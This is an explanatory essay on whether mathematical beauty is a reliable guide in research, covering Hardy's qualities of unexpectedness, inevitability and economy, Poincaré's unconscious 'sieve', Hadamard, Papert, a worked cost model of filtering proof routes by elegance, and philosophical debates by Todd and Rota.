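# Beauty as a guide in mathematical research

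## What is mathematical beauty, and what might it be a sign of?

Mathematical beauty is the quality people attribute to a piece of mathematics when it gives them a pleasure like that of a poem or a tune. Mathematicians use the word freely, with "elegant" as a near synonym and "ugly" as the opposite. Many say that beauty decides which problems they work on and which methods they prefer, and some trust an idea more because they find it beautiful. An aesthetic judgement calls a theorem, proof or theory beautiful, elegant or ugly based on one's response to it. Whether such judgements deserve trust depends on what one takes them to be a sign of, which mathematicians who praise beauty seldom specify.

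A theorem is a statement that someone has proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning in which each step follows from earlier steps or from agreed starting points, so anyone who accepts the starting points has to accept the conclusion. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect to be true but that nobody has yet proved. A famous example is the twin prime conjecture, which concerns the primes, the whole numbers above 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves. It states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. The Riemann hypothesis, a much harder statement about the distribution of the primes, became a theorem when AI proved it in 2026, as the algebraist Srivastava (2026) recounts in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows a search without guaranteeing the right answer. "Try the small cases first" is a heuristic,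 and "follow the beautiful idea" may be another.

### What people call beautiful

People call several kinds of mathematical thing beautiful, including objects such as the symmetrical solids of Greek geometry. Blåsjö (2025), in *Book review*, an appraisal of Alan Cain's long history of mathematical beauty, highlights a puzzle about Archimedes, who reportedly found thirteen "semi-regular" solids. A fourteenth solid, the pseudo-rhombicuboctahedron, looks like one of the thirteen with a section twisted out of line. Archimedes missed it if he was using a technical definition, but his list is complete if he went by symmetry or by eye.

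People also call statements and proofs beautiful, and a beautiful statement can have an ugly proof. The four-colour theorem is the statement that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a very large number of cases. Blåsjö calls this proof ugly, as many others have, and quotes an early reaction that God would not have allowed such a proof to be the best one available for so beautiful a theorem. Some mathematicians doubt that statements are the right place to look for beauty. Tony Gardiner, whose comment on a 1990 survey appears in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), thought that theorems usually are not beautiful and that the appeal lies in the ideas and the proofs.

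Whole theories can also be beautiful, and Srivastava takes his example from his own field. In ordinary algebra, a two-dimensional space never has the same structure as a three-dimensional one. In 1962 William Leavitt constructed algebras for which this fails, because one copy of the algebra has the same structure as *n* copies side by side. These might have remained oddities, but about four decades later algebraists recognised that one can build an algebra from any directed graph (a set of dots joined by arrows). They found that Leavitt's algebras come from a single dot with *n* loops, and that properties which had seemed hard to control are visible in the graph. Srivastava finds it beautiful that an oddity became an instance of a pattern.

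### Euclid's proof and Hardy's three qualities

Most discussions of mathematical beauty start from *A Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy, 1940), a short defence of the profession that the English number theorist G. H. Hardy (1877–1947) wrote when he felt that his creative years were over. Hardy compared the mathematician to a painter or a poet, as a maker of patterns, but with patterns made of ideas, and he called beauty "the first test" of the result. He admitted that he could not define beauty and gave examples instead. The best known is Euclid's proof, from about 300 BC, that there are infinitely many primes.

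The proof goes like this. Take any finite list of primes, say 2, 3 and 5. Multiply them together and add one:

2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31.

The number 31, which is 2 × 3 × 5 + 1, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2, 3 or 5, so none of these primes divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so 31 must have one that is missing from the list (in this case 31 itself). The same argument works for any finite list of primes *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ᵣ. The number *p*₁*p*₂⋯*p*ᵣ + 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of them, so it has a prime factor that is not on the list, and therefore no finite list contains every prime.

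The new number need not be prime, though people often think it must be. A note from the University of Cambridge gives the smallest counterexample made by multiplying the first few primes and adding 1: 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The proof still works because neither 59 nor 509 is on the original list.

Hardy set the proof out slightly differently. He supposed that the primes come to an end, applied the construction to the complete list, and reached a contradiction. Alan Cain, in the notes to Hardy and Cain (2019), *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology*, points out that Euclid made no such supposition. Euclid showed how to find a further prime outside any given collection, using three primes to stand for any number of them. He wrote that the primes are "more than any assigned multitude", and PrimePages' *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes (c. 300 BC)*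 traces this wording to the Greek habit of thinking about things one can always extend rather than completed infinite totals.

Hardy wrote that this proof and the Greek proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction both have "a very high degree of unexpectedness, combined with inevitability and economy". Each of these qualities can be seen in the steps above.

The *unexpectedness* of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes lies in its method. Euclid multiplies the known primes together, which seems like a way to get numbers as far from prime as possible, and then adds one. The obvious approach would be to find a rule that generates the primes, or at least a way of getting from one prime to the next.

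A proof has *inevitability* when its conclusion must follow once the first step is taken. In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the first step is to multiply all the primes on a finite list and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, but some prime must divide it, so the list is incomplete. A reader may be surprised by the choice of number and still find nothing to object to in what follows.

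*Economy* means that the tools are simple relative to the conclusion. The proof uses multiplication, division with remainder and the fact that every number has a prime factor to reach a conclusion about an infinite collection. It follows a single line of argument, without splitting into cases. Hardy considered proof by "enumeration of cases" one of the duller forms of mathematical argument, which helps to explain the reception of the four-colour proof a generation later.

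Other mathematicians have given lists that overlap with Hardy's. John von Neumann, in a lecture that Cain quotes, wanted a problem that is easy to state and very hard to get hold of, followed by a surprising twist that makes it easy. If the reasoning has to be long, he wanted a simple general principle to explain the detours. Louis Mordell, who later held Hardy's chair at Cambridge, added that the reader should grasp the meaning of the result at once. He also described ugliness, which Hardy had largely neglected. He listed heavy calculation in the service of results that nobody cares about, too many indices, and generalisation for its own sake. The lists agree well enough to show that "beauty" means something in mathematics, but they can't be used to measure it, because surprise depends on what the reader already knew, and the same proof will strike a beginner and a specialist differently.

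### Beauty and seriousness

Mordell's complaint about results that nobody cares about raises a separate consideration, which Hardy called seriousness. Hardy wrote that the best mathematics is *serious* as well as beautiful. His example of beauty without seriousness was the chess problem, a composed position in which the solver has to find, for instance, a forced mate. He regarded chess problems as genuine mathematics and thought that anyone who calls one beautiful is responding to mathematical beauty, if of a humble sort. But however ingenious and surprising the moves are, the problem is trivial, by which he meant unimportant.

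Hardy defined the seriousness of a theorem as the significance of the ideas it connects. He considered an idea significant if it links in a natural and illuminating way with a large body of other mathematical ideas, whether or not it has practical uses. A serious theorem is likely to lead to important advances, but he regarded these as evidence of its seriousness rather than what makes it serious, just as Shakespeare's influence on English is evidence of the quality of his poetry. *Fruitfulness* is the tendency of a result or method to lead to further good results, and unlike seriousness it leaves a record that historians can inspect.

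Hardy named two ingredients of seriousness, generality and depth. To illustrate a lack of generality, he used a fact from a book of recreations, that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-figure numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). The statement is true and a little surprising, but neither it nor its proof extends to anything else of interest.

Hardy had more trouble with depth. He pictured mathematical ideas as arranged in layers, with the whole numbers near the top and harder notions below, and called a theorem deep if it depended on the lower layers. He thought Euclid's theorem important but shallow. He considered the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate count of primes below any large number, much deeper, because every proof then known used the theory of functions of a complex variable. In a 1922 lecture that Cain reprints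 in part, Hardy judged it extraordinarily unlikely that anyone would find a proof without that theory, and added that such a proof would show his view of the subject to be wrong. Atle Selberg found one in 1948, the year after Hardy died. A leading expert had misjudged what a theorem in his own field depended on, which is some reason for caution about a trained sense of how mathematics fits together.

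Hardy recognized that beauty and seriousness are not cleanly separate. He wrote that a theorem's beauty "depends a great deal on its seriousness", compared this with the way a line of verse gains from the ideas it expresses, and declined to argue the point because he had no qualifications in aesthetics. He also conceded that the triviality of chess problems interferes with comparing them to theorems on purely aesthetic grounds. The philosopher C. D. Broad, in a 1941 review reproduced in MacTutor's *Reviews of G H Hardy's Apology* (2020), suggested that Hardy should have separated the proposition from the reasoning that establishes it. Broad felt that in the two Greek examples the beauty lies mainly in the reasoning and the seriousness mainly in the conclusion, though in more complicated cases the reasoning and the conclusion would each contribute to both. The review in Plus' *A mathematician's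 apology* (2016) ties beauty more closely to importance, claiming that no one would call the fact about 8712 beautiful, because it is not important enough.

The overlap makes it hard to test beauty as a guide. If mathematicians find a theorem more beautiful because they know that it matters, then beautiful theorems will tend to matter even if beauty can't predict which theorems will matter.

### Three claims about what beauty indicates

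Srivastava calls beauty one of the most reliable signals that mathematicians "have found the right way to see something", and asks them to respect it as a guide to truth. He supports this with Euclid's proof and the Leavitt algebras. Such remarks are common, and they conflate at least three claims about what beauty is a sign of: that a statement is true, that a result will matter, and that a line of work will succeed.

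Beauty can be a useful sign of truth only where the truth is still open, as it is for conjectures, unfinished arguments, and theories in physics, which are ultimately tested by experiment. Once a theorem has a correct proof, beauty adds no further evidence that it is true. Euclid's proof is beautiful, but people believe its conclusion because the steps are valid, and the four-colour theorem is just as true even though its proof is ugly. A collection of beautiful proofs of known theorems, however large, is therefore no evidence that beauty indicates truth. Physics also provides counterexamples. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a university course whose teachers told students about beautiful physical theories that proved false or had no predictive power.

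Importance differs from truth, since an unimportant result like the fact about 8712 is as certain as anything in Euclid. The Leavitt algebras illustrate fruitfulness, since Leavitt's 1962 theorem was already proved and the later theory of graphs made it no truer. They are weak evidence that beauty predicts fruitfulness, because Srivastava describes them after the subject has grown. A fair test would also count the algebraic oddities that charmed someone in 1962 and then led nowhere. How fruitful a result seems also depends on when and where one looks for its consequences. According to Clark University's online edition of the *Elements*, Euclid never uses his theorem on primes again in that work, whereas Hardy considered it vital to the whole of arithmetic.

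Success is also a separate matter. A line of work succeeds if it gets where the researcher was trying to go, and that depends on the available methods as much as on the goal. The appeal of the twin prime conjecture drew one researcher into a project that succeeded on its own terms but produced a result of modest importance and did not settle whether the conjecture is true. Weijie Su, a statistician and OpenAI researcher, told Han Yangmei (韩扬眉, 2026) of the newspaper *China Science Daily* that he had known the conjecture since primary school and that its simplicity and beauty had left a deep impression on him. In August 2026 he tried it on an internal version of the model GPT-6 Astra. The work showed that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, lowering a bound that had stood at 246 for twelve years. Su did not regard this as a major advance in mathematics. The conjecture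 itself, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, remained unproved. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, explains that the sieve methods behind such bounds, which filter the whole numbers for likely primes, cannot isolate the primes exactly, even for pairs, without information far beyond current reach.

Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. A record of beautiful conjectures that later proved true would support beauty as a guide to truth, but it would leave open whether those conjectures were worth studying. Beautiful results that later proved influential are relevant to whether beauty is a sign of importance. Testing whether beauty is a sign of success would require knowing about abandoned attempts as well as completed ones, and abandoned attempts are seldom published.

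### What it takes to be reliable

A guide is reliable for a stated target if it is right more often than some alternative guide would be. The word "reliable" is meaningless unless both the target and the alternative are specified.

Some invented figures show why beauty's success rate has to be compared with the alternatives. Suppose that mathematicians had called 100 conjectures beautiful before anyone settled them, and that 80 proved true. If 80 out of 100 plain conjectures from the same period also proved true, beauty carried no information, and the high rate only reflects that mathematicians do not publish conjectures at random. If 50 of the plain ones proved true, beauty did carry information. It might still be the poorer guide, because a mathematician who ignored it and had a computer check the first million cases of each conjecture might have been right 95 times. For choosing problems,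 the alternatives would be different, such as a colleague's advice or the number of known theorems that an answer would bear on. A heuristic that is often wrong can still be worth using if the alternatives are worse or take more effort.

It also matters who is judging. David Wells, who organised the 1990 survey that drew Gardiner's comment, concluded that the idea that mathematicians agree about beauty is grossly oversimplified. If two mathematicians disagree about whether a conjecture is beautiful, and each treats beauty as a sign of truth, at least one of them is being misled.

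The timing of the judgement matters most. Hardy chose two theorems that had been admired for over two thousand years, and Srivastava chose a theory he had already seen succeed. A working mathematician has to judge much earlier, before having a proof or knowing what the result will lead to. Henri Poincaré thought the aesthetic sense acts even earlier, filtering ideas before they reach conscious attention.

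## How does a sense of beauty steer research?

The French mathematician Poincaré gave the best-known account of how beauty could guide discovery in his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, known in English as "Mathematical Creation". He observed that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but that the possible combinations are endless and nearly all are worthless. He concluded that to invent is to choose the few useful ones, which reveal a general law through their analogy with other facts.

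A mathematician can't make this choice by inspecting every candidate, because that would take more than a lifetime. Most of the useless ones never come to mind. Poincaré compared the mathematician to an examiner in the second round of an examination, who meets only the candidates who passed the first. In the essay, he tries to explain how this first selection happens.

In Poincaré's account, the process starts with conscious effort, often days of it, that seems to lead nowhere. He pictured ideas as atoms hooked to a wall. The effort unhooks the ones that might reasonably yield a solution, and they keep moving after the mathematician has turned to something else. They collide and form large numbers of combinations, blindly and outside awareness. Only the combinations that most affect the mathematician's feelings become conscious, and in mathematics the relevant feeling is the sense of beauty,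 which Poincaré called a "delicate sieve". The mathematician then has to check the result consciously, because a sudden idea arrives with a feeling of certainty that is sometimes mistaken. Poincaré noticed such mistakes especially in ideas that came to him in bed, half asleep.

Poincaré also considered the possibility that the unconscious mind has better judgement than the conscious mind and forms only promising combinations of ideas. He said he would hate to accept that. He didn't have to if the sense of beauty selected the promising ones, because the unconscious mind could then produce combinations mechanically.

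### Why the beautiful ideas should be the useful ones

The sieve helps only if beautiful combinations tend to be useful. Poincaré thought they do, because we find a combination beautiful when its parts fit together so well that we can take in the whole without effort while still seeing the details. Seeing the whole in this way lets us foresee a law, and he held that only facts that reveal a law are worth having. He concluded that "the useful combinations are precisely the most beautiful".

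For example, someone who adds the odd numbers from 1 to 99 by hand learns only that they total 2,500. But the odd numbers can also be laid out as L-shaped borders of dots, with one dot, then three around its corner, then five around those. Each border turns a square into the next larger square, so the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². The arrangement is pleasing, and it also gives the answer to every sum of the same kind.

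Poincaré (1908) described the benefit as "economy of thought" in *Poincaré on the future of mathematics*, a reprint of another chapter from the same book. When an argument is short enough to see at a glance, one can tell at once what to change to make it fit a similar problem. Surprise also helps, since it comes from seeing together things that nobody had connected.

This argument makes it plausible that beauty helps people notice laws, but it doesn't justify the word "precisely". That word also implies that every useful combination is beautiful from the start, but some become beautiful only later. The Leavitt algebras, for example, had no visible pattern for a sieve to pick out until algebraists connected them with graphs.

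### The omnibus at Coutances

Poincaré's evidence was the story of how he discovered the functions he named Fuchsian. They extend a familiar idea. The sine function repeats, taking the same value again whenever its input increases by 2π. Elliptic functions repeat in two directions, so that copies of one parallelogram fill the plane and the function behaves identically on each copy. A Fuchsian function is defined on a disc and repeats under transformations of the form

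*z* → (*az* + *b*)/(*cz* + *d*),

which carry the tiles of a pattern on the disc onto one another.

Poincaré spent two weeks trying to prove that Fuchsian functions could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that one class of these functions does exist. He then consciously worked out how to write them as quotients of two series, guided by the analogy with elliptic functions.

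He then left his home in Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. At Coutances, as he put his foot on the step of an omnibus, he realized that his transformations were those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which more than one parallel to a given line can pass through the same point. The transformations that move the tiles are the rigid motions of that geometry, which leave every length unchanged, as measured in that geometry. He felt certain, carried on with his conversation, and checked the idea when he got home. Later, on a cliff walk, he had a similar idea about a question in arithmetic that had seemed unrelated, and it led him to further Fuchsian functions. The solution to the last difficulty came to him in the street during his military service.

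The idea at Coutances connected distant subjects. *Poincaré and complex function theory* (Gray, 2010) describes the work as the first use of non-Euclidean geometry outside pure geometry. Documents also support part of the story. Poincaré did this work for a prize competition of the Paris Academy of Sciences, which accepted entries until 1 June 1880. *Autour de pratiques algébriques de Poincaré* (2012) dates three supplements that he sent to the Academy to 28 June, 6 September and 20 December of that year. Gray found them in the archives in 1995. According to *Henri Poincaré and his "model" of hyperbolic geometry* (Nabonnand, 2016), the first supplement identifies Poincaré's transformations with those of non-Euclidean geometry, so he had the idea by late June 1880.

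No document can confirm that the idea came suddenly, though, or what was going on in his mind beforehand, and he published the story some 28 years later. More fundamentally, beauty plays no part in the events as he tells them. He mentions suddenness, certainty and an analogy, and brings in the sieve only afterwards to explain why these ideas surfaced and others didn't. He couldn't compare them with the ideas the sieve had supposedly rejected, because he was never aware of those. This leaves the account open to *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a method by its successes when its failures have been forgotten. His conscious sense of where the truth lay had also been wrong for the first fortnight.

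Poincaré called the sieve "only a hypothesis". His one supporting observation was that sudden ideas which failed verification would usually have been elegant had they been true. A journal had recently surveyed mathematicians about their working habits, and he reported that most of those who replied agreed with him, but he had finished the outline of his essay before he saw their replies.

### Hadamard's defence

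The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who had helped to prove the prime number theorem in 1896, built his book *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945) on Poincaré's essay. He considered two simpler explanations of sudden insight, that a rested mind works better and that a break allows a false lead to fade. He accepted that these explain some discoveries, particularly when months separate the first attempt from the solution. But on either explanation the solution should come during a new bout of work, and Poincaré's came as he boarded an omnibus, chatting to a companion.

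If one trusts Poincaré's memory, this is a fair argument that some of the work is unconscious, but it doesn't show that beauty sorts the results. For that claim, Hadamard relied on his own experience, which matched Poincaré's, and on letters from colleagues who had volunteered the same view. The psychologist Graham Wallas accepted that great mathematicians need an aesthetic instinct but doubted that it alone could drive their thought. Hadamard replied that Wallas had confused what moves a person to work on something with how the solution is found.

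Hadamard also saw a danger in focusing too narrowly. He compared the mind to a hunting cartridge, which is useless if the shot scatters widely but narrowly misses the target if it hardly scatters at all. He listed important results that followed almost immediately from his own work but that he had missed, usually because he was concentrating on something else.

### Pleasure in an equation

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and computer scientist at MIT, tried to observe aesthetic guidance in other people. In *The Mathematical Unconscious*, Papert (1978) describes asking people with little mathematical training to think aloud while trying to prove that √2 is not a fraction. They supposed that √2 = *p*/*q* for whole numbers *p* and *q*, and rewrote the equation repeatedly with no clear idea where they were going. One person tried √2 × *q* = *p*, then 2 = *p*²/*q*², and eventually *p*² = 2*q*².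 Everyone who had become at all involved showed excitement and pleasure on reaching this equation, before they could say what to do next, and some got no further. After that they hardly looked back at the earlier versions.

Their pleasure was justified, because the proof takes only a few lines. Since *p*² = 2*q*², *p*² is even, and so *p* is even. Then *p* = 2*r* for some whole number *r*, which gives 4*r*² = 2*q*², so *q*² = 2*r*² and *q* is even too. But any fraction can be reduced until its top and bottom have no common factor, so we can choose *p* and *q* that are not both even. This contradiction shows that the supposition is false.

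Papert suspected that the pleasure of rewriting √2 = *p*/*q* as *p*² = 2*q*² drew on sources outside mathematics. The root disappears, *p* moves from a minor role to the main one, and the figure 2 appears in two different roles, like a pun. He agreed with Poincaré that feeling guides mathematical thought but doubted that people are born with or without a special mathematical sense. He argued that schools do so little to develop a feeling for mathematical beauty that the rarity of talent is no evidence that the feeling is innate.

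He offered the episode as an illustration, not as proof of a theory. Some participants had explicitly set out to get rid of the square root, so they may simply have enjoyed reaching a goal. The search was also conscious throughout, so it is not evidence for Poincaré's unconscious sieve.

Papert also compared this proof with a quicker one. Every prime factor of a square occurs an even number of times, so *p*² has an even number of prime factors, while 2*q*² has an odd number because of the extra 2. The two therefore can't be equal. Many people admired the brilliance of the quicker proof, but it is immediate only for someone used to seeing whole numbers as products of primes. For anyone else it takes several extra steps and loses its charm. What people can take in at a glance therefore depends on what they have learned, which is hard to reconcile with Poincaré's idea of a single sensibility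 that all real mathematicians share.

### Choosing, generating and evaluating

Poincaré's sieve and the pleasure of Papert's participants both act while the work is under way. In *Aesthetic Considerations in Mathematics* (2011), Nathalie Sinclair, who studies mathematics education, calls this the generative role of the aesthetic, in which a felt response to a pattern suggests what to try next. Drawing partly on interviews with mathematicians, she distinguishes it from a motivational role, which attracts people to a problem or repels them from it, and an evaluative role, which concerns the merit of results such as theorems and proofs.

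Hadamard had already argued that beauty motivates research. He considered the choice of a problem one of the most important things in research, and he thought the sense of beauty was "almost the only useful" guide to it. For example, Jean Bernoulli asked which curve would let a small heavy body slide from one point to another in the least time. Hadamard thought that only the beauty of this problem could have tempted Bernoulli, and the theory that grew out of such problems later improved mechanics. In 1893 Hadamard solved a problem about determinants (numbers computed from square tables of numbers) with no use in mind, and the result proved essential to a theory that Ivar Fredholm published in 1900. According to Hadamard, Élie Cartan studied a class of transformations in 1913 only for their beauty, and some fifteen years later physicists needed them to understand electrons.

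A believer in beauty picked these cases after they had succeeded, so Hadamard's own failures are more informative. He noticed that a set of transformations mixing space and time leaves the equation for the propagation of light unchanged, but remarked that they obviously had no physical meaning. These transformations became the basis of Einstein's theory of relativity. He also dropped a question in geometry and so missed some beautiful properties that André Bloch later discovered, because he had "underestimated the beauty of the question", as he explained.

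If every good problem that failed to attract someone was a beautiful problem whose beauty went unnoticed, then the theory that beauty guides research is too easy to defend, because no missed opportunity could count against it. Hadamard loosened the theory further by saying that people could choose whether to call the feeling that a problem deserves attention a feeling of beauty.

A sense of beauty can also turn mathematicians away from ideas. Sinclair quotes the French mathematician Charles Hermite, who recoiled in "dread and horror" from continuous functions that have no derivative, whose graphs have no breaks but no definite slope. She notes that mathematicians have often reacted badly to new ideas they later accepted and sometimes came to admire.

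A sense of beauty also steers research when mathematicians judge a finished proof unsatisfactory and go back to look for a better one. Carl Friedrich Gauss gave six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave on division. One correct proof was enough to establish the theorem, so he must have wanted something else from the other five. Sinclair cites Wolfgang Krull's view that mathematicians want their theorems to look evident and compelling as well as to be correct.

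### When a filter is worth using

Poincaré also pointed out that short arguments let a mathematician foresee whether a long calculation "is worth undertaking". A sense of beauty can therefore be useful even if most of the ideas it favours fail. When an idea takes weeks to test, a quick judgement that reduces the number of tests can save a great deal of time.

Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović (2024), in *Reflecting on beauty*, borrow a comparison from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful is judging, for reasons he couldn't easily put into words, that it is the kind of horse that wins races. They argue that mathematical beauty similarly points to what is fruitful. The trainer's judgment helps him when he can enter only a few horses, even if most of his picks lose.

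Suppose that one in 50 possible routes to a proof works, that one in ten looks elegant, and that one in ten of the elegant routes works. Suppose also that a mathematician needs an hour to judge whether a route looks elegant and 80 hours to test it. Of every 500 routes, 10 work and 50 look elegant, but only 5 do both. If she tests only the elegant routes, nine in ten of them will fail, and she will miss half of the routes that would have worked.

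If she tests routes at random, she needs 50 tests on average, which take 100 weeks. If she tests only elegant ones, she needs 10 tests, which take 20 weeks. She has to look at 100 routes to find 10 elegant ones, which adds 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. Even with poor taste, she therefore needs 22.5 weeks instead of 100.

In general, let *p* be the share of all routes that work, *q* the share of elegant routes that work, and *s* the share of routes that look elegant. Let *t* be the time a test takes and *g* the time a glance takes. If elegant routes take as long to test as the others, the filter saves time when

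(*t* + *g*/*s*)/*q* < *t*/*p*.

The left side is the average time to success with the filter, and the right side is the average time without it. Changing the invented figures changes the verdict:

| Invented case | Testing routes at random | Testing only elegant routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 elegant routes works; each test takes two weeks | 100 weeks | 22.5 weeks |
| 1 in 50 elegant routes works, the same as for all routes; each test takes two weeks | 100 weeks | 112.5 weeks |
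| 1 in 50 elegant routes works, but an elegant route takes half a week to test | 92.5 weeks | 37.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 elegant routes works; a computer tests each route in a minute | 50 minutes | just over 100 hours |

If elegant routes are no likelier to work than others and take just as long to test, looking for them wastes 12.5 weeks. But elegant routes are often short and therefore quicker to test, in which case the mathematician saves more than a year by trying them first. A preference for short, graspable arguments can therefore be sensible even for someone who has no reason to think that beauty is a sign of truth.

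With the figures from the first case, filtering routes by beauty saves time only if a test takes more than two and a half hours. A computer that tests a route in a minute would lose time by first making a judgement that takes an hour, which is one reason why machines may find proofs that people would pass over. If Poincaré was right that the filter works unconsciously, however, the judgements take the mathematician almost no time, and the filter saves time even when tests are shorter.

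The figures also hold only if some elegant routes work. Some theorems may have only long, ugly proofs, and a mathematician who tests only elegant routes will never prove them and can discover this only by failing. If one elegant route in ten worked, she would have about a 4 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row. After 30 failures, which would take her more than a year at two weeks a test, she should suspect that her taste doesn't suit the problem.

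## Is "beautiful" a judgement of taste or another word for understanding?

A mathematician can try the elegant routes to a proof first without knowing what elegance is, but to judge how far to trust that preference, she needs to know what she means by "beautiful". Philosophers have given two main answers. According to the *reductive account*, "beautiful" in mathematics stands for a merit that isn't aesthetic, usually that a theorem or proof helps people understand something. According to the *literal account*, the word means much the same as it does when applied to a painting, and it expresses a real aesthetic response.

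The answer affects what beauty could be evidence of. If "beautiful" means "gives understanding", then an expert who calls a proof beautiful is saying that it gives understanding, which is direct evidence that it does. If the word expresses a pleasure, that pleasure may or may not go along with understanding, truth or importance, and someone has to show that it does.

### Todd's dilemma

The philosopher Rom Harré made an early case for the reductive account in a 1958 paper on what he called "quasi-aesthetic appraisals". Breitenbach and Rizza, in *Introduction to Special Issue on Aesthetics in Mathematics*, group him with Nick Zangwill and Cain Todd, who also doubt that such appraisals are genuinely aesthetic. All three wrote mainly about science, but their arguments also apply to mathematics.

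Todd published his version of the argument in 2008 and restated it in a later paper, *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs*. It starts from an idea that goes back to Kant, that aesthetic pleasure is *disinterested*: we enjoy the thing for its own sake, not because it is useful or teaches us something. If the beauty of a proof is independent of its merits as a proof, then beauty gives no reason to prefer one proof to another as mathematics, and appeals to it look "simply irrational", a phrase of Todd's quoted in Blåsjö's *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty* (2018). If beauty instead coincides with those merits, then mathematicians call a proof elegant because it is simple, economical and illuminating. Anyone would use the same criteria to call it good mathematics, so "elegant" adds nothing.

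Todd thought that mathematicians' habits suggest "beautiful" is another word for understanding. Nobody seems to call a proof clumsy because it is symmetrical or simple, whereas a critic might well fault a painting for its symmetry. Mathematicians also seem to disagree about beauty less than critics do, and they use a small vocabulary for it, calling proofs elegant or clumsy but seldom kitsch or graceful. Todd accepted that they feel real pleasure, but he took it to be intellectual satisfaction, the kind that comes from solving a problem.

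These contrasts with art are weaker than they look. Mordell complained about generalisation for its own sake, although Hardy counted generality as a merit. David Wells found a good deal of disagreement in his survey. When Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked mathematicians to rate proofs, the ones rated simple did not tend to be the ones rated beautiful, which counts against the view that "beautiful" is shorthand for "simple".

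The dilemma also overlooks the possibility that beauty is a real aesthetic quality and a useful sign of mathematical merit. A strawberry's redness is distinct from its ripeness, but the two are related, so shoppers sensibly use colour to judge ripeness. Only experience could show how good a sign beauty is.

Todd has since moved towards this middle ground. He draws on research into *epistemic feelings*, or feelings about one's own knowledge. A quiz contestant who presses the buzzer before recalling the answer is acting on a feeling of knowing, and experiments suggest that such feelings are often accurate. Todd proposes that the pleasure of a beautiful proof is a "feeling of fittingness", which arises when the mind monitors its own work and registers that the work and its object suit each other. He regards this feeling as both aesthetic and epistemic.

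His example comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from an eight-by-eight grid, the remaining 62 squares can't be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. When the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, but every domino covers one square of each. Gowers remarks that the idea is unexpected and yet seems very natural once understood.

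Feelings of this kind can also mislead. Todd mentions the well-known fallacious proofs that 1 = 2, one version of which starts by supposing that *a* = *b* and that neither is zero:

*a*² = *ab*

*a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*²

(*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*)

*a* + *b* = *b*

2*b* = *b*

2 = 1

Every line seems to follow smoothly from the last, but the fourth divides both sides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. A reader who relies on the feeling that the steps fit together gets no warning of the error.

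### Rota: beauty as enlightenment

Gian-Carlo Rota, who taught mathematics and philosophy at MIT, gave the most influential reductive account. In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty* (1997), he asked what mathematicians mean by "beautiful". He doubted Hardy's appeal to unexpectedness, because plenty of unexpected arguments are not beautiful. He looked at why mathematicians ask "What is this good for?" about results they already know are true. Checking a proof's logic doesn't show what role the result plays in its theory or how it relates to other results. Rota called this missing understanding *enlightenment*, and he thought that mathematicians who call a theorem beautiful mean that it enlightens them.

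Gian-Carlo Rota thought mathematicians say "beautiful" when they mean "enlightening" because they dislike vagueness. Enlightenment comes in degrees, and mathematicians, he wrote, "universally dislike any concepts admitting degrees". He thought beauty does not come in degrees, so the word lets them acknowledge enlightenment without admitting how fuzzy it is.

Rota also described the *light-bulb mistake*, in which people forget the long preparation they needed to appreciate a beautiful theorem and remember a sudden flash. Poincaré avoided it by including the fortnight of failure in his story of the omnibus. If Rota is right, an expert's quick judgement of beauty rests on years of preparation, and may be a poor filter in a field that she hasn't studied.

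Rota held that beauty is as objective as truth, yet he also thought it depends on the period and the school. A theorem can be beautiful to one generation and trivial to the next, and a proof often seems beautiful only to people who know its clumsier predecessors. This makes sense if beauty is enlightenment, because how much a proof teaches someone depends on what they already know, but it also means that whether someone finds a proof beautiful depends partly on them and not only on the proof.

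The philosopher Montano (2014), in *On Non-literal Approaches*, objects that some beautiful mathematics does not enlighten. His main example is proof by contradiction, which Hardy admired as "one of a mathematician's finest weapons". In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole had already complained that such proofs force us to agree without clarifying our understanding. Rota could answer that we can admire a method without finding every proof that uses it beautiful, and that some proofs by contradiction do enlighten. For example, the quick proof that √2 is irrational, which counts prime factors, also shows why no square number can be twice another.

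Rota's definition has more trouble with short steps in proofs. In *Indiscrete Thoughts* (1996), he named "a brilliant step in an otherwise undistinguished proof" as the most common instance of mathematical beauty, but a single step can hardly show a theorem's place in a theory. If Rota replied that the step helps connect the premises with the conclusion, Montano would point out that every step does that, so every step would be beautiful. Rota would then have to say that some steps do far more of the connecting than others, which is plausible but vaguer than his definition.

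Montano also rejects Rota's explanation that mathematicians avoid the word "enlightening" because enlightenment comes in degrees and they dislike fuzzy concepts. Beauty comes in degrees too. People call one proof more beautiful than another, and Wells published a ranking of theorems by beauty. A mathematician who disliked fuzzy concepts would therefore avoid both words. This seems to refute Rota's explanation, although mathematicians could still be responding to enlightenment when they call a proof beautiful.

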